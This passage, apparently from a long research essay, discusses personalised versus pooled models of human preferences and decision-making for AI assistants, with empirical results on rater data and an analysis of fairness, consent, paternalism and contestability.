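where b measures how generous the rater is and a measures how far they stretch the scale. The table shows the error on ratings that the models had not seen, in points on the 100-point scale.

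| How the model sets a and b | Typical error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Same values for everyone | 25.5 | – |
| Each rater's own data | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Each rater's values, shrunk towards the average | 23.3 | 8.6% |

This varies the planner rather than the reward, since people share the reward model's scores and differ in how they turn them into ratings. How to interpret *a* is less certain, because someone who spreads out their ratings may simply care more, the same confound that affects β.

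The variance of b between raters was 115.7 and the variance of the noise was about 552, so the break-even point for b is around five ratings. Estimating both a and b takes more data. Individual fits needed 20 ratings per person to match the pooled model, while the shrunk fits did better than the pooled model at five. With about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than pooling, which should not happen on average if the formula's assumptions hold. Perhaps the noise estimates are poor with so few ratings. *PEBS* recommends using the pooled model until a person has given five ratings.

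Most of the gain came from learning who gives high marks in general. Shrinking b alone reduced the error by 7.5 per cent, and shrinking a alone reduced it by 0.7 per cent. Neither correction helps an assistant choose between two answers for Ben, because shifting or stretching his scale leaves their order unchanged, so the pooled and shrunk models both picked the preferred answer 68.3 per cent of the time. The corrections can help when only Ana has rated one answer and only Ben has rated the other.

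The gain was 7.6 per cent when the method predicted people's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.9 per cent when it predicted ratings for a conversation it had not seen. Some of what looked like a rater's personal habit therefore seems to have come from the conversation. Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1 per cent of raters, as one would expect of a method that improves the average.

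### What a group label is worth

*PEBS* tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English could predict a rater's a or b. After a correction for the number of tests, only the link between gender and b remained, and gender explained 1.8 per cent of the variation in b.

The formula can turn such figures into an equivalent number of observations. If groups account for a share s of the variance between people, giving everyone their group's average cuts the universal model's error by that share. Partial pooling cuts it by w. A group label is therefore worth as much as the number of observations that makes w equal to s:

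n = (σ²/τ²) × s/(1 − s)

Knowing a rater's gender is worth less than a tenth of one rating. Country is more informative about patience. Falk and colleagues found that it explained 13.5 per cent of the variation in patience. With a break-even point of 16 observations, knowing a person's country is worth 2.5 observations of that person, or about six if correcting for noise raises the share explained to 27 per cent. A designer could shrink each person's estimate towards their country's average instead of the world's, but after 100 observations of that person this would barely change the error.

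Group labels can be more useful when they relate closely to the question. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that grouping people by a single demographic trait mostly did not improve predictions of their answers. The exception was a set of opinion questions, for which politics and religion were the most informative traits. These predictions are about what people think, and they don't separate what people want from how they plan.

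Groups based on behaviour look somewhat more promising. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) sorted 21 summary raters into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The two models picked the preferred summary 53.2 and 52.7 per cent of the time, against 52.1 per cent for a single model. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and a difference this small from one preliminary experiment could easily be chance.

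*P-GenRM* (2026) combines a person's own history with learned "prototypes", which are groups of users with similar preferences. On PRISM, its accuracy rose from 65.3 per cent without prototypes to 67.5 per cent with 50, then fell slightly with 100 or more. According to *PEBS*, the prototype method also predicted ratings in new conversations better than individual shrinkage did, improving on the pooled model by 8.1 per cent compared with 5.9 per cent. Grouping people by behaviour can help because it uses differences that matter for the task, which may have little to do with demographic traits.

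### Personal rewards and a strong shared model

Most comparisons of pooled and individual models vary the reward. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's reward into a shared part and a personal deviation, which they shrank towards zero. They fitted this model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot answers by people in five countries. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 choices each.

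On the Community Alignment dataset, the model predicted new choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the reward model it started from, but the whole gain came from the part shared across people. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The deviations did not help even among the 37 people with at least 250 choices.

High variance hurt the predictions of LoRe, an earlier method that does not shrink its estimates for each person towards a shared average. LoRe correctly predicted 99.5 per cent of the choices it had trained on but only 61 per cent of new ones. The original reward model, with no personalisation, correctly predicted 64 per cent of the new choices.

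Fitting a separate reward for each person might not have improved predictions because people hardly differ, or because the method cannot detect their differences. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested the method on simulated users with strongly conflicting tastes. A single shared reward predicted 52 per cent of these users' choices, and each user's own reward predicted 91 per cent. When they planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, the figures were 57 and 88 per cent. The method can evidently detect large differences, but it could still miss weaker or more complicated ones.

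Other work on PRISM suggests that people do differ, but that accounting for their differences doesn't improve predictions much. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found stable differences in how people weigh features such as an answer's length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate these weights well. The best use of personal information raised accuracy on new choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model raised it by 1.11. They also describe a follow-up that recruited 530 of the participants again two years later, in which training on a person's own choices gave only marginal gains over training on everyone's.

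*P-GenRM* reports much larger effects of personal data. On a different dataset, its accuracy rose from 59.8 per cent with one past choice per user to 64.6 with two and 72.7 with three, then levelled off. But the comparison includes no pooled model, so it doesn't show whether personalising beats a strong shared reward. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that adding a user's profile helped some models and not others, so the value of personal data also depends on how well a model can use it.

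### Fitting planners instead of rewards

Planner differences are easy to miss in these tests. One version of Eldagla and colleagues' model had a single shared direction of reward that each user could multiply by their own number, which is equivalent to a shared reward with a personal β. It did not improve accuracy, but accuracy can reveal a difference in β only when a user's number is negative, which happened in 13 of 1,000 fits. A positive β changes how often someone picks the better answer, but not which answer is better. To detect differences in positive β, a designer has to score the predicted probabilities. When the model gives Ben a 73 per cent chance of picking B, he should pick it about 73 per cent of the time.

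Cai and Li vary the planner directly. In their model, users share the same preferences but differ in attentiveness, η:

P(user prefers A's answer) = 0.5 + η × (p − 0.5)

Here p is the share of attentive people who would prefer A's answer. The method estimates how η varies across the population, then combines this with each user's record, as partial pooling does. Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 choices each, removed the 20 per cent who seemed least attentive and trained a language model on the remaining choices. This model beat the original 1 to 6 percentage points more often than a model trained on everyone's choices did.

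The simulated users behave as the model assumes, so the result does not show how much real users differ in attentiveness. The analysis also assumes that A is better equally often for every user. Like other methods that assume shared preferences, it can therefore misclassify a difference in taste as carelessness.

### New users, old data and privacy

A new user has no data, so w is zero and partial pooling starts from the universal model. The first few choices are the difficult period. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, its method can learn a new person's weights on the common reward functions from very few comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues tested a similar design on 60 new people. With five choices from each person, its predictions were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than predictions that treated everyone as average, and they were never more accurate with up to 50 choices.

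*PerSPL* (2026) tries to get more out of a new user's few choices by having the model predict the user's preferences among further answers, then training it on those predictions. This could help if the first predictions are good, but it cannot add information about Ben that his own choices did not contain.

Asking people what they prefer may require less data, provided the question is concrete. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings. People's ratings of how much they valued general qualities, such as factual accuracy or creativity, did not predict how much weight they gave length.

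Long histories cause a different problem because people change. Suppose Ben's k falls from 1 to 0.25 after the assistant has made 100 observations. Ten observations later, averaging all 110 still gives an estimate of about 0.88, with a squared error of 1.6, compared with 0.48 for the universal model. Using only the latest ten observations would reduce the error to 0.40, and shrinking that estimate towards the population average would reduce it to 0.24. A personalised model therefore needs a rule for discarding old data. Even then, people whose habits change quickly will never supply enough recent data for a precise estimate.

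Personal models also require a record that links a person's choices over time. *PEBS* needs stable rater identities, so it could not fit individual raters in HelpSteer2, a well-known dataset whose publishers had not released those identities. The parameters are also sensitive, since a list of people with a high k would be useful to anyone selling expensive loans. Partial pooling offers some protection because the calculation for Ben needs only his own data and three numbers about the population: μ, τ² and σ². His phone could do the calculation without sending his purchases anywhere, though somebody would first have to share data so that the designer could estimate those numbers.

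### Questions that tell people apart

The break-even point depends on the noise in each observation, and a good choice of questions can reduce it. For pairwise choices under the Boltzmann rule, Liu and colleagues give the information from a question as

P(1 − P) × (difference between the options)²

where P is the probability of one of the answers, and the difference is in the feature whose weight the designer wants to learn. A question is therefore useful when the options differ a lot in that respect and the answer is still hard to predict.

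Suppose the assistant knows that a person has either Ana's k or Ben's, with equal probability, and that β is 1. It offers a choice between some reward now and 18 in a year. The delayed reward is worth 14.4 now to someone like Ana and 9 to someone like Ben. If the immediate reward is 5, both types will almost certainly wait, so that answer barely changes the odds. If it is 11.7, halfway between 9 and 14.4, the two types will usually answer differently, and a single answer raises the probability of one type from 50 to 94 per cent.

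This assumes the assistant knows what the rewards are worth to the person. If it doesn't, it should ask about the bonus a year in advance instead.

Questions that reveal the planner may reveal little about the reward. A question with an obvious answer can help show who is paying attention, but it teaches the designer almost nothing about which answers people like. In Cai and Li's simulations, attentive users were easiest to identify when one of the two chatbots was nearly always better. Filtering then recovered 6 of the 9 percentage points that the designer would have gained by knowing everyone's true attentiveness. When the chatbots were equally good, filtering recovered none of the 8 available points.

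Choosing questions well matters most when people will answer only a few. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that selecting comparisons by their expected information gave better data when annotations were limited, while a different method produced better rankings when they were almost unlimited. The effort each question takes also matters. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) recommends a short series of pairwise choices because picking the best answer from a large pool requires reading every answer.

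### Deciding whether a separate model pays

A designer can use these results to test a personalised or group model before building it into an assistant:

1. **Measure the noise.** Ask some people the same questions twice. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) does this with 20 scenarios about how a robot should act, so that it can tell real differences between participants from careless or inconsistent answers.
2. **Estimate the spread between people.** Subtract the noise from the variance of people's individual averages. If averages of ten observations have a variance of 0.65 and σ² is 4, τ² is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25.
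3. **Forecast the gain.** *PEBS* used a short pilot to predict the improvement from shrinkage to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets of numerical ratings. On a fifth, where people chose from a five-point scale, it predicted 18 per cent and the actual gain was 0.5, so a forecast can't replace a test.
4. **Improve the pooled model first.** Otherwise personal parameters may get the credit for correcting mistakes that affect everyone.
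5. **Predict held-out choices.** Fit the universal, group, personalised and partially pooled models to people's earlier choices and compare their predictions of later ones, keeping whole conversations or tasks separate. The score should cover probabilities as well as the number of correct predictions.
6. **Swap people's parameters.** Predict Ben's choices with a randomly chosen person's parameters. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulations, using a user's own parameters instead raised accuracy by 40 percentage points, but on the real datasets it made almost no difference.
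7. **Repeat the comparison for different amounts of data.** This shows how many observations a person should supply before the assistant starts using their own parameters. The designer should also check the results for people far from the average and for each group, since a better average can conceal harm to some of them.

If no separate model predicts better than the universal one, the designer can keep the universal model for now and add an artificial difference to the data to check that the test could have detected one. If a personalised model predicts better, the designer still has to decide whether to personalise the reward or the planner. More choices of the same kind may not settle this, so the test should include some choices that people make well in advance.

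## Fairness: who bears the errors of each kind of model

The model with the best average score on held-out choices may still make large errors about some people, and which people those are depends on the kind of model. A universal planner does worst on people unlike the majority in its data, a population-specific planner on people unlike the rest of their group, and a personalised planner on people who have supplied little data.

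### People unlike the majority

Suppose 90 per cent of the people in a dataset come from one group and 10 per cent from another, and the groups' average log k differs by an amount δ. The single value with the lowest average squared error lies 0.1δ from the majority's average and 0.9δ from the minority's. The squared error this adds is 81 times as large for people in the minority as for people in the majority, and more data in the same proportions would not reduce it.

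The damage depends on what the assistant does with its estimate. Suppose most people in the data are present-biased, so the designer gives everyone a k of 1 and has the assistant correct for the bias. When the Ben who misses his family spends his bonus on a visit, the assistant infers that he is impulsive and locks his next bonus in a savings account. The visit was worth 20 to him and saving only 14.4, so the assistant overrides his real preference to correct a bias he doesn't have.

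According to *Human irrationality* (2021), earlier work found that a more accurate model of how someone behaves gives better estimates of what they want. People whose mistakes resemble those the model predicts will therefore tend to get better help. Adjusting the rationality parameter β is only a partial remedy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that fitting β is useful, but cautions against treating all human behaviour as noisily rational.

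A universal model can also misread people whose circumstances limit what they do. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) describe a health algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. It rated Black patients as less ill than equally sick white patients, which cut their access to extra care by more than half. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it judged how much people want something by how much they buy, without considering what they can afford.

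### People unlike their group

Separate models for the two groups would remove the error from the difference in their averages, but not the errors from variation within each group. Suppose 40 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other are present-biased, and the assistant locks up bonuses only for the first group. Then 60 per cent of the people it restricts are not present-biased, and it does nothing for the people in the second group who are. Separate models for each country would make many errors like these, because country explains only a small share of the variation in how people choose.

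A group model can also make a chatbot give less weight to what a person says. Suppose 80 per cent of a chatbot's users prefer short answers, and Ben says he prefers long ones. If the chatbot's model of his group has people reporting their preference correctly 88 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule gives a 65 per cent probability that he really prefers long answers. If the figure is 73 per cent, the probability falls to 40 per cent, and the chatbot will keep giving him short ones. Ben would then have to state his preference twice to be believed as much as someone from a group rated at 88 per cent who stated it once.

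In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. The assistant's figure of 73 per cent may come from data instead of prejudice, and may be right on average for Ben's group. But if Ben is careful, the assistant still gives him too little credibility because other people in his group are careless. The figure may also be wrong, if the model has counted the group's unusual tastes as unreliability.

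### People with little data

A personalised model learns from a person's own choices, but it needs to observe enough of them to be accurate. In the earlier example of partial pooling, the expected squared error in a person's log k fell from 0.25 for a new user to 0.034 after a hundred observations. The error will stay closer to 0.25 for people who pay in cash, share a phone with relatives or refuse to let an app track them. The assistant will treat them as roughly average, so its errors will be largest for those who are far from average.

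Credit scoring seems to have the same problem. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that US credit scores are noisier for historically underserved groups, mainly because these groups' credit records contain less information rather than because the models fit them badly. If the same is true of planner models, closing the gap would take more data or more informative questions, not a better model. But some of these people have good reasons not to want to share more about themselves.

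### Two conditions for fair use

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a minimum standard for models that use group attributes such as age and sex. Each group that provides this information should get better predictions in return, or at least not worse ones. Write R(h) for the average error of model h on the members of a given group. The two conditions of *fair use* are then

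R(personalised model) ≤ R(generic model)

R(personalised model) ≤ R(personalised model, told that they belong to another group)

Suriyakumar and colleagues name two conditions that a personalised model must meet. *Rationality* means that no group has a reason to prefer a generic model that ignores group membership. *Envy-freeness* means that no group would get better predictions by pretending to be any other group. A designer who already has a personalised model can check both by training one more model, the generic one.

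Models often fail this check. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, with and without their age and sex. The errors below are for the training data, but the test data showed the same pattern.

| Group | People | Error of generic model | Error of personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
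| Women aged 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men aged 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Personalisation helped on average but made predictions worse for young men and older women. This can happen when a model makes one adjustment for age and another for sex, because it cannot represent effects specific to a combination of the two. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate this with invented data in which all young men and old women have a condition, while young women and old men do not. The best model of this kind raises a person's score for being young and for being female. It classifies the young men and old women correctly but misclassifies all 24 young women, because they receive both increases. Personalisation still reduces the total number of errors from 50 to 24.

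A planner that adjusted k separately for country and age could fail in the same way, because Falk and colleagues found that age affects patience differently in different countries.

Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated the check on six clinical datasets. With the standard method, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate in four of the six, though a few of these results may be false alarms because the significance level was a lenient 10 per cent. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (2022), give an example from a standard income dataset. Adding sex, race and immigration status reduced the overall error from 19.5 to 19.3 per cent, but the error rose in six of the eight groups. The largest group's error fell by only 0.4 points, but the group was large enough for this to outweigh the increases elsewhere in the average.

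### Repairing a model that harms a group

The simplest remedy is to use the generic model for any group that the personalised one harms. Another is to use a *decoupled* model, which learns only from that group's data. Suriyakumar and colleagues tried both on a model that predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Using race and sex significantly increased the error for Black men and for men recorded as neither Black nor white. The personalised model also made wrong predictions for 55.5 per cent of Black women, which is worse than guessing. A decoupled model reduced their error by more than 30 percentage points, but this figure is rough because the test set had only about 400 patients across six groups.

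Neither remedy always works. A decoupled model has less data to learn from, which is a serious problem for small groups. Giving each combination of traits its own adjustment can also shift the harm to another group. In one of the six datasets, this helped older men but made predictions worse for older women. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that the designer may prefer not to ask for an attribute that brings no clear benefit.

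These conditions are harder to apply to planners than to medical predictions. A hospital eventually finds out whether a patient died, but an assistant may never find out what Ben wanted. A planner could predict a group's choices perfectly while attributing all of them to impulsiveness, and it would pass both conditions if the designer measured only errors in predicting choices. To check whether the assistant infers people's wants fairly, the designer needs evidence such as tasks with known rewards or choices people make well in advance.

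### When nobody can tell whether a group is worse off

Checking every group becomes difficult quickly as attributes are added, because j yes-or-no attributes divide people into 2ʲ groups. Ten attributes make 1,024 groups, so a sample of 10,000 people has fewer than ten people per group on average.

Cornelis and colleagues calculate how reliable any test could be under these conditions. The test has to decide between two possibilities: either personalisation fails to help at least one group, or it improves accuracy by at least ε in every group. Its error is the average of two rates, namely how often it wrongly declares that every group benefits and how often it fails to notice that they all do. Tossing a coin gives an error of 50 per cent. For d groups with m people each, the worst-case error of even the best test is at least

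½ × (1 − √((1 + ε²)ᵐ − 1) / (2√d))

This version of the formula is for predictions that are either right or wrong, and it assumes that exactly one of the two models is right about each person. In practice, the models are usually both right or both wrong. If exactly one is right for only a share s of people, Cornelis and colleagues' more general theorem replaces ε² in the formula with ε²/s. The table shows the results for 10,000 people and an ε of one percentage point.

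| Attributes | Groups | People per group | Minimum error if the models differ on everyone | Minimum error if they differ on 10% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 35.8% | no limit |
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 43.3% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 46.8% | 36.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 312 | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9 | 49.98% | 49.93% |

"No limit" means only that the theorem does not rule out a reliable test. With ten attributes, even the best test is hardly better than a coin toss in the worst case, whichever column applies. Suppose personalisation has no average effect on any group, and each person is equally likely to get a better or a worse prediction. In about two of the 1,024 groups of nine, all nine people would then get a worse prediction by chance (1,024/2⁹ = 2). It would be hard to distinguish these groups from one that personalisation harms on average. Cornelis and colleagues' proof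 covers tests for harm as well as benefit.

With ten attributes, a designer would need about 69,000 people per group, or 71 million in total, to bring the minimum error down to 25 per cent. If the models differed on only 10 per cent of people, about 7 million would be enough to remove this barrier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues earlier calculated that a designer with data on 50,000 people can use at most three attributes and still detect a one-point gain. Under the newer bound, the designer can use only one attribute if the error is to be at most 25 per cent.

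These are worst cases, and real data may be easier to test. Large harms are also easier to detect than small ones, but the problem still arises with ordinary datasets. Cornelis and colleagues predicted whether hospital patients would stay longer than three days, using two age bands and two racial categories. Personalisation appeared to increase the prediction error by 2.2 percentage points for younger non-white patients and by 0.3 points for older ones, and to reduce it for white patients in both age bands. They were testing for an improvement of 0.2 points, and any test for it would have had an error of at least 40 per cent in the worst case.

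When they predicted the length of the stay instead, all four groups gained, and the minimum error was below 5 per cent. The size of an error gives more information than whether a prediction was right or wrong. Suppose people's individual gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation ten times the average gain the designer wants to detect. With three attributes, each group then needs at least about 220 people, compared with 22,000 in the worst case for right-or-wrong predictions. This is another reason to score a planner on its predicted probabilities and not only on how often its top prediction is correct.

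A fully personalised planner takes separate models for groups to the extreme by treating each person as a group of one. The designer can check whether personalisation helps people on average, but checking whether it helps a particular person requires data on many of that person's choices. The people with the least data are therefore the least likely to find out if personalisation has made things worse for them.

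### One standard of rationality or equal accuracy

A supporter of the universal planner could say that fairness requires one standard of rationality. If an assistant treats one person's spending as a sign of what they want, but treats the same spending by someone from another country as impulsive, it does not treat them as equals. One planner for everyone prevents this, and the designer doesn't have to collect anyone's nationality or age.

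The opposing view is that people are entitled to equal accuracy. An assistant that applies Ana's planner to both Ana and Ben will interpret her correctly but misinterpret him, and the apparent neutrality of using one planner for everyone does not help Ben.

Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "standard". A doctor can define health the same way for everyone and still adjust the dose to a patient's weight. A designer can likewise make one normative assumption for everyone, for example that abandoning a savings plan on payday is a mistake, and still estimate separately how likely each person is to abandon one. Equal treatment is a strong argument against using different norms for different groups, but a much weaker one against giving Ben his own k, especially if the estimate comes from his own choices and not from his nationality.

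Equal accuracy has a problem too, because a designer can achieve it by making predictions worse for the people a model serves well. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that equality between groups is a suitable aim in lending and hiring, but less so in medicine, where the relevant principles are to help patients and avoid harming them. An assistant can be in either kind of situation. When it advises Ben about his own money, a more accurate model of Ana does him no harm, and the sensible aim is to avoid preventable errors. Equal accuracy matters much more when the assistant chooses a restaurant for both of them, because a poor estimate of Ben's wants can mean that Ana regularly gets her way.

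### When to correct a bias

An assistant that has accurately estimated Ben's bias may still be wrong to act on it. *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), by Colin Camerer and four colleagues, defends *asymmetric paternalism*, or policies that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to people who don't.

The bonus example shows how much this depends on the design. Suppose some of the people who spend their bonuses are present-biased and get 10 from spending, while the rest are visiting family and get 20. Everyone would get 18 from saving, which is worth 14.4 at a k of 0.25. By that measure, locking up the money leaves each biased person 4.4 better off and each of the others 5.6 worse off. A compulsory lock does more good than harm only if more than 56 per cent of the spenders are biased.

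Now suppose people can opt out until shortly before payday, and the effort of doing so is equivalent to a loss of 0.5. Those who want to visit their families will opt out and lose only 0.5. Present-biased people still plan to save at that point, so they are likely to leave the lock in place. The policy then does more good than harm if at least just over 10 per cent of the spenders are biased, and the assistant doesn't have to work out who they are.

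Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue against such policies in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). They say policymakers don't know people's true preferences, how strong their biases are, or what they already do to control themselves. Ben, for example, might already give part of his pay to his sister for safekeeping. They would also object to using a k of 0.25 to measure everyone's gains. If we instead use the k of 1 that the present-biased Ben has on payday, saving is worth only 9 to him, and the lock leaves him worse off by 1. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this objection harder to answer, because no amount of behaviour can show which k should count. This seems a good reason to avoid compulsory corrections, but a weaker one against a default that people can easily refuse in advance.

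### Consent

Suriyakumar and colleagues connect fair use to consent. If a model makes worse predictions for people who report their group, those people would do better to withhold the information or lie about it, and a system that uses it anyway is in effect coercive. Fair use removes this incentive for the group as a whole. But an individual can still do worse even if their group gains on average, so they warn against assuming that people consent just because a model satisfies fair use. Some people may also reasonably decide that a small gain in accuracy isn't worth the loss of privacy.

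One way to respect that decision is to let people choose whether to opt into personalisation each time the system makes a prediction, as Hailey James and colleagues propose in *Participatory Systems for Personalized Prediction* (2023). Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly argue that if an invasive test for tumour type would not improve the prediction for a cancer patient, the patient should be told this before deciding whether to have the test. An assistant that asks for Ben's bank records could likewise tell him how much they usually improve its advice.

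Consent is harder to arrange for a planner than for a medical form. Ben can leave a question about his age blank, but an assistant can estimate his k from purchases he made for other reasons, and he may not know the estimate exists.

### Contesting a model of one's own biases

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) lets people contest certain decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. This right could cover the refusal of a loan, but probably not an assistant that makes the button for spending hard to find. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. They propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences beforehand and letting people challenge unreasonable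 ones.

A model of someone's biases is unusually hard to challenge, because the assistant can treat the person's objection as a sign of the bias. If Ben says on payday that he wants to spend the money, the assistant may reply that a present-biased person would say that. But if it accepted whatever he said, its estimate would be useless when he most needs it. A fair procedure needs evidence that could count for either side, such as what Ben says a year ahead. Until it has such evidence, the assistant could stop restricting him without changing its estimate.

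Ben also has to understand what he is contesting. Cornelis and colleagues prove that personalisation can leave accuracy unchanged for every group while making the explanations of a model's predictions better for some groups and worse for others. A designer therefore has to check explanations separately from accuracy. A simple planner is easier to explain, because the assistant can translate a k of 1 into a sentence that Ben can dispute: "You seem to value $100 in a year's time about as much as $50 today."
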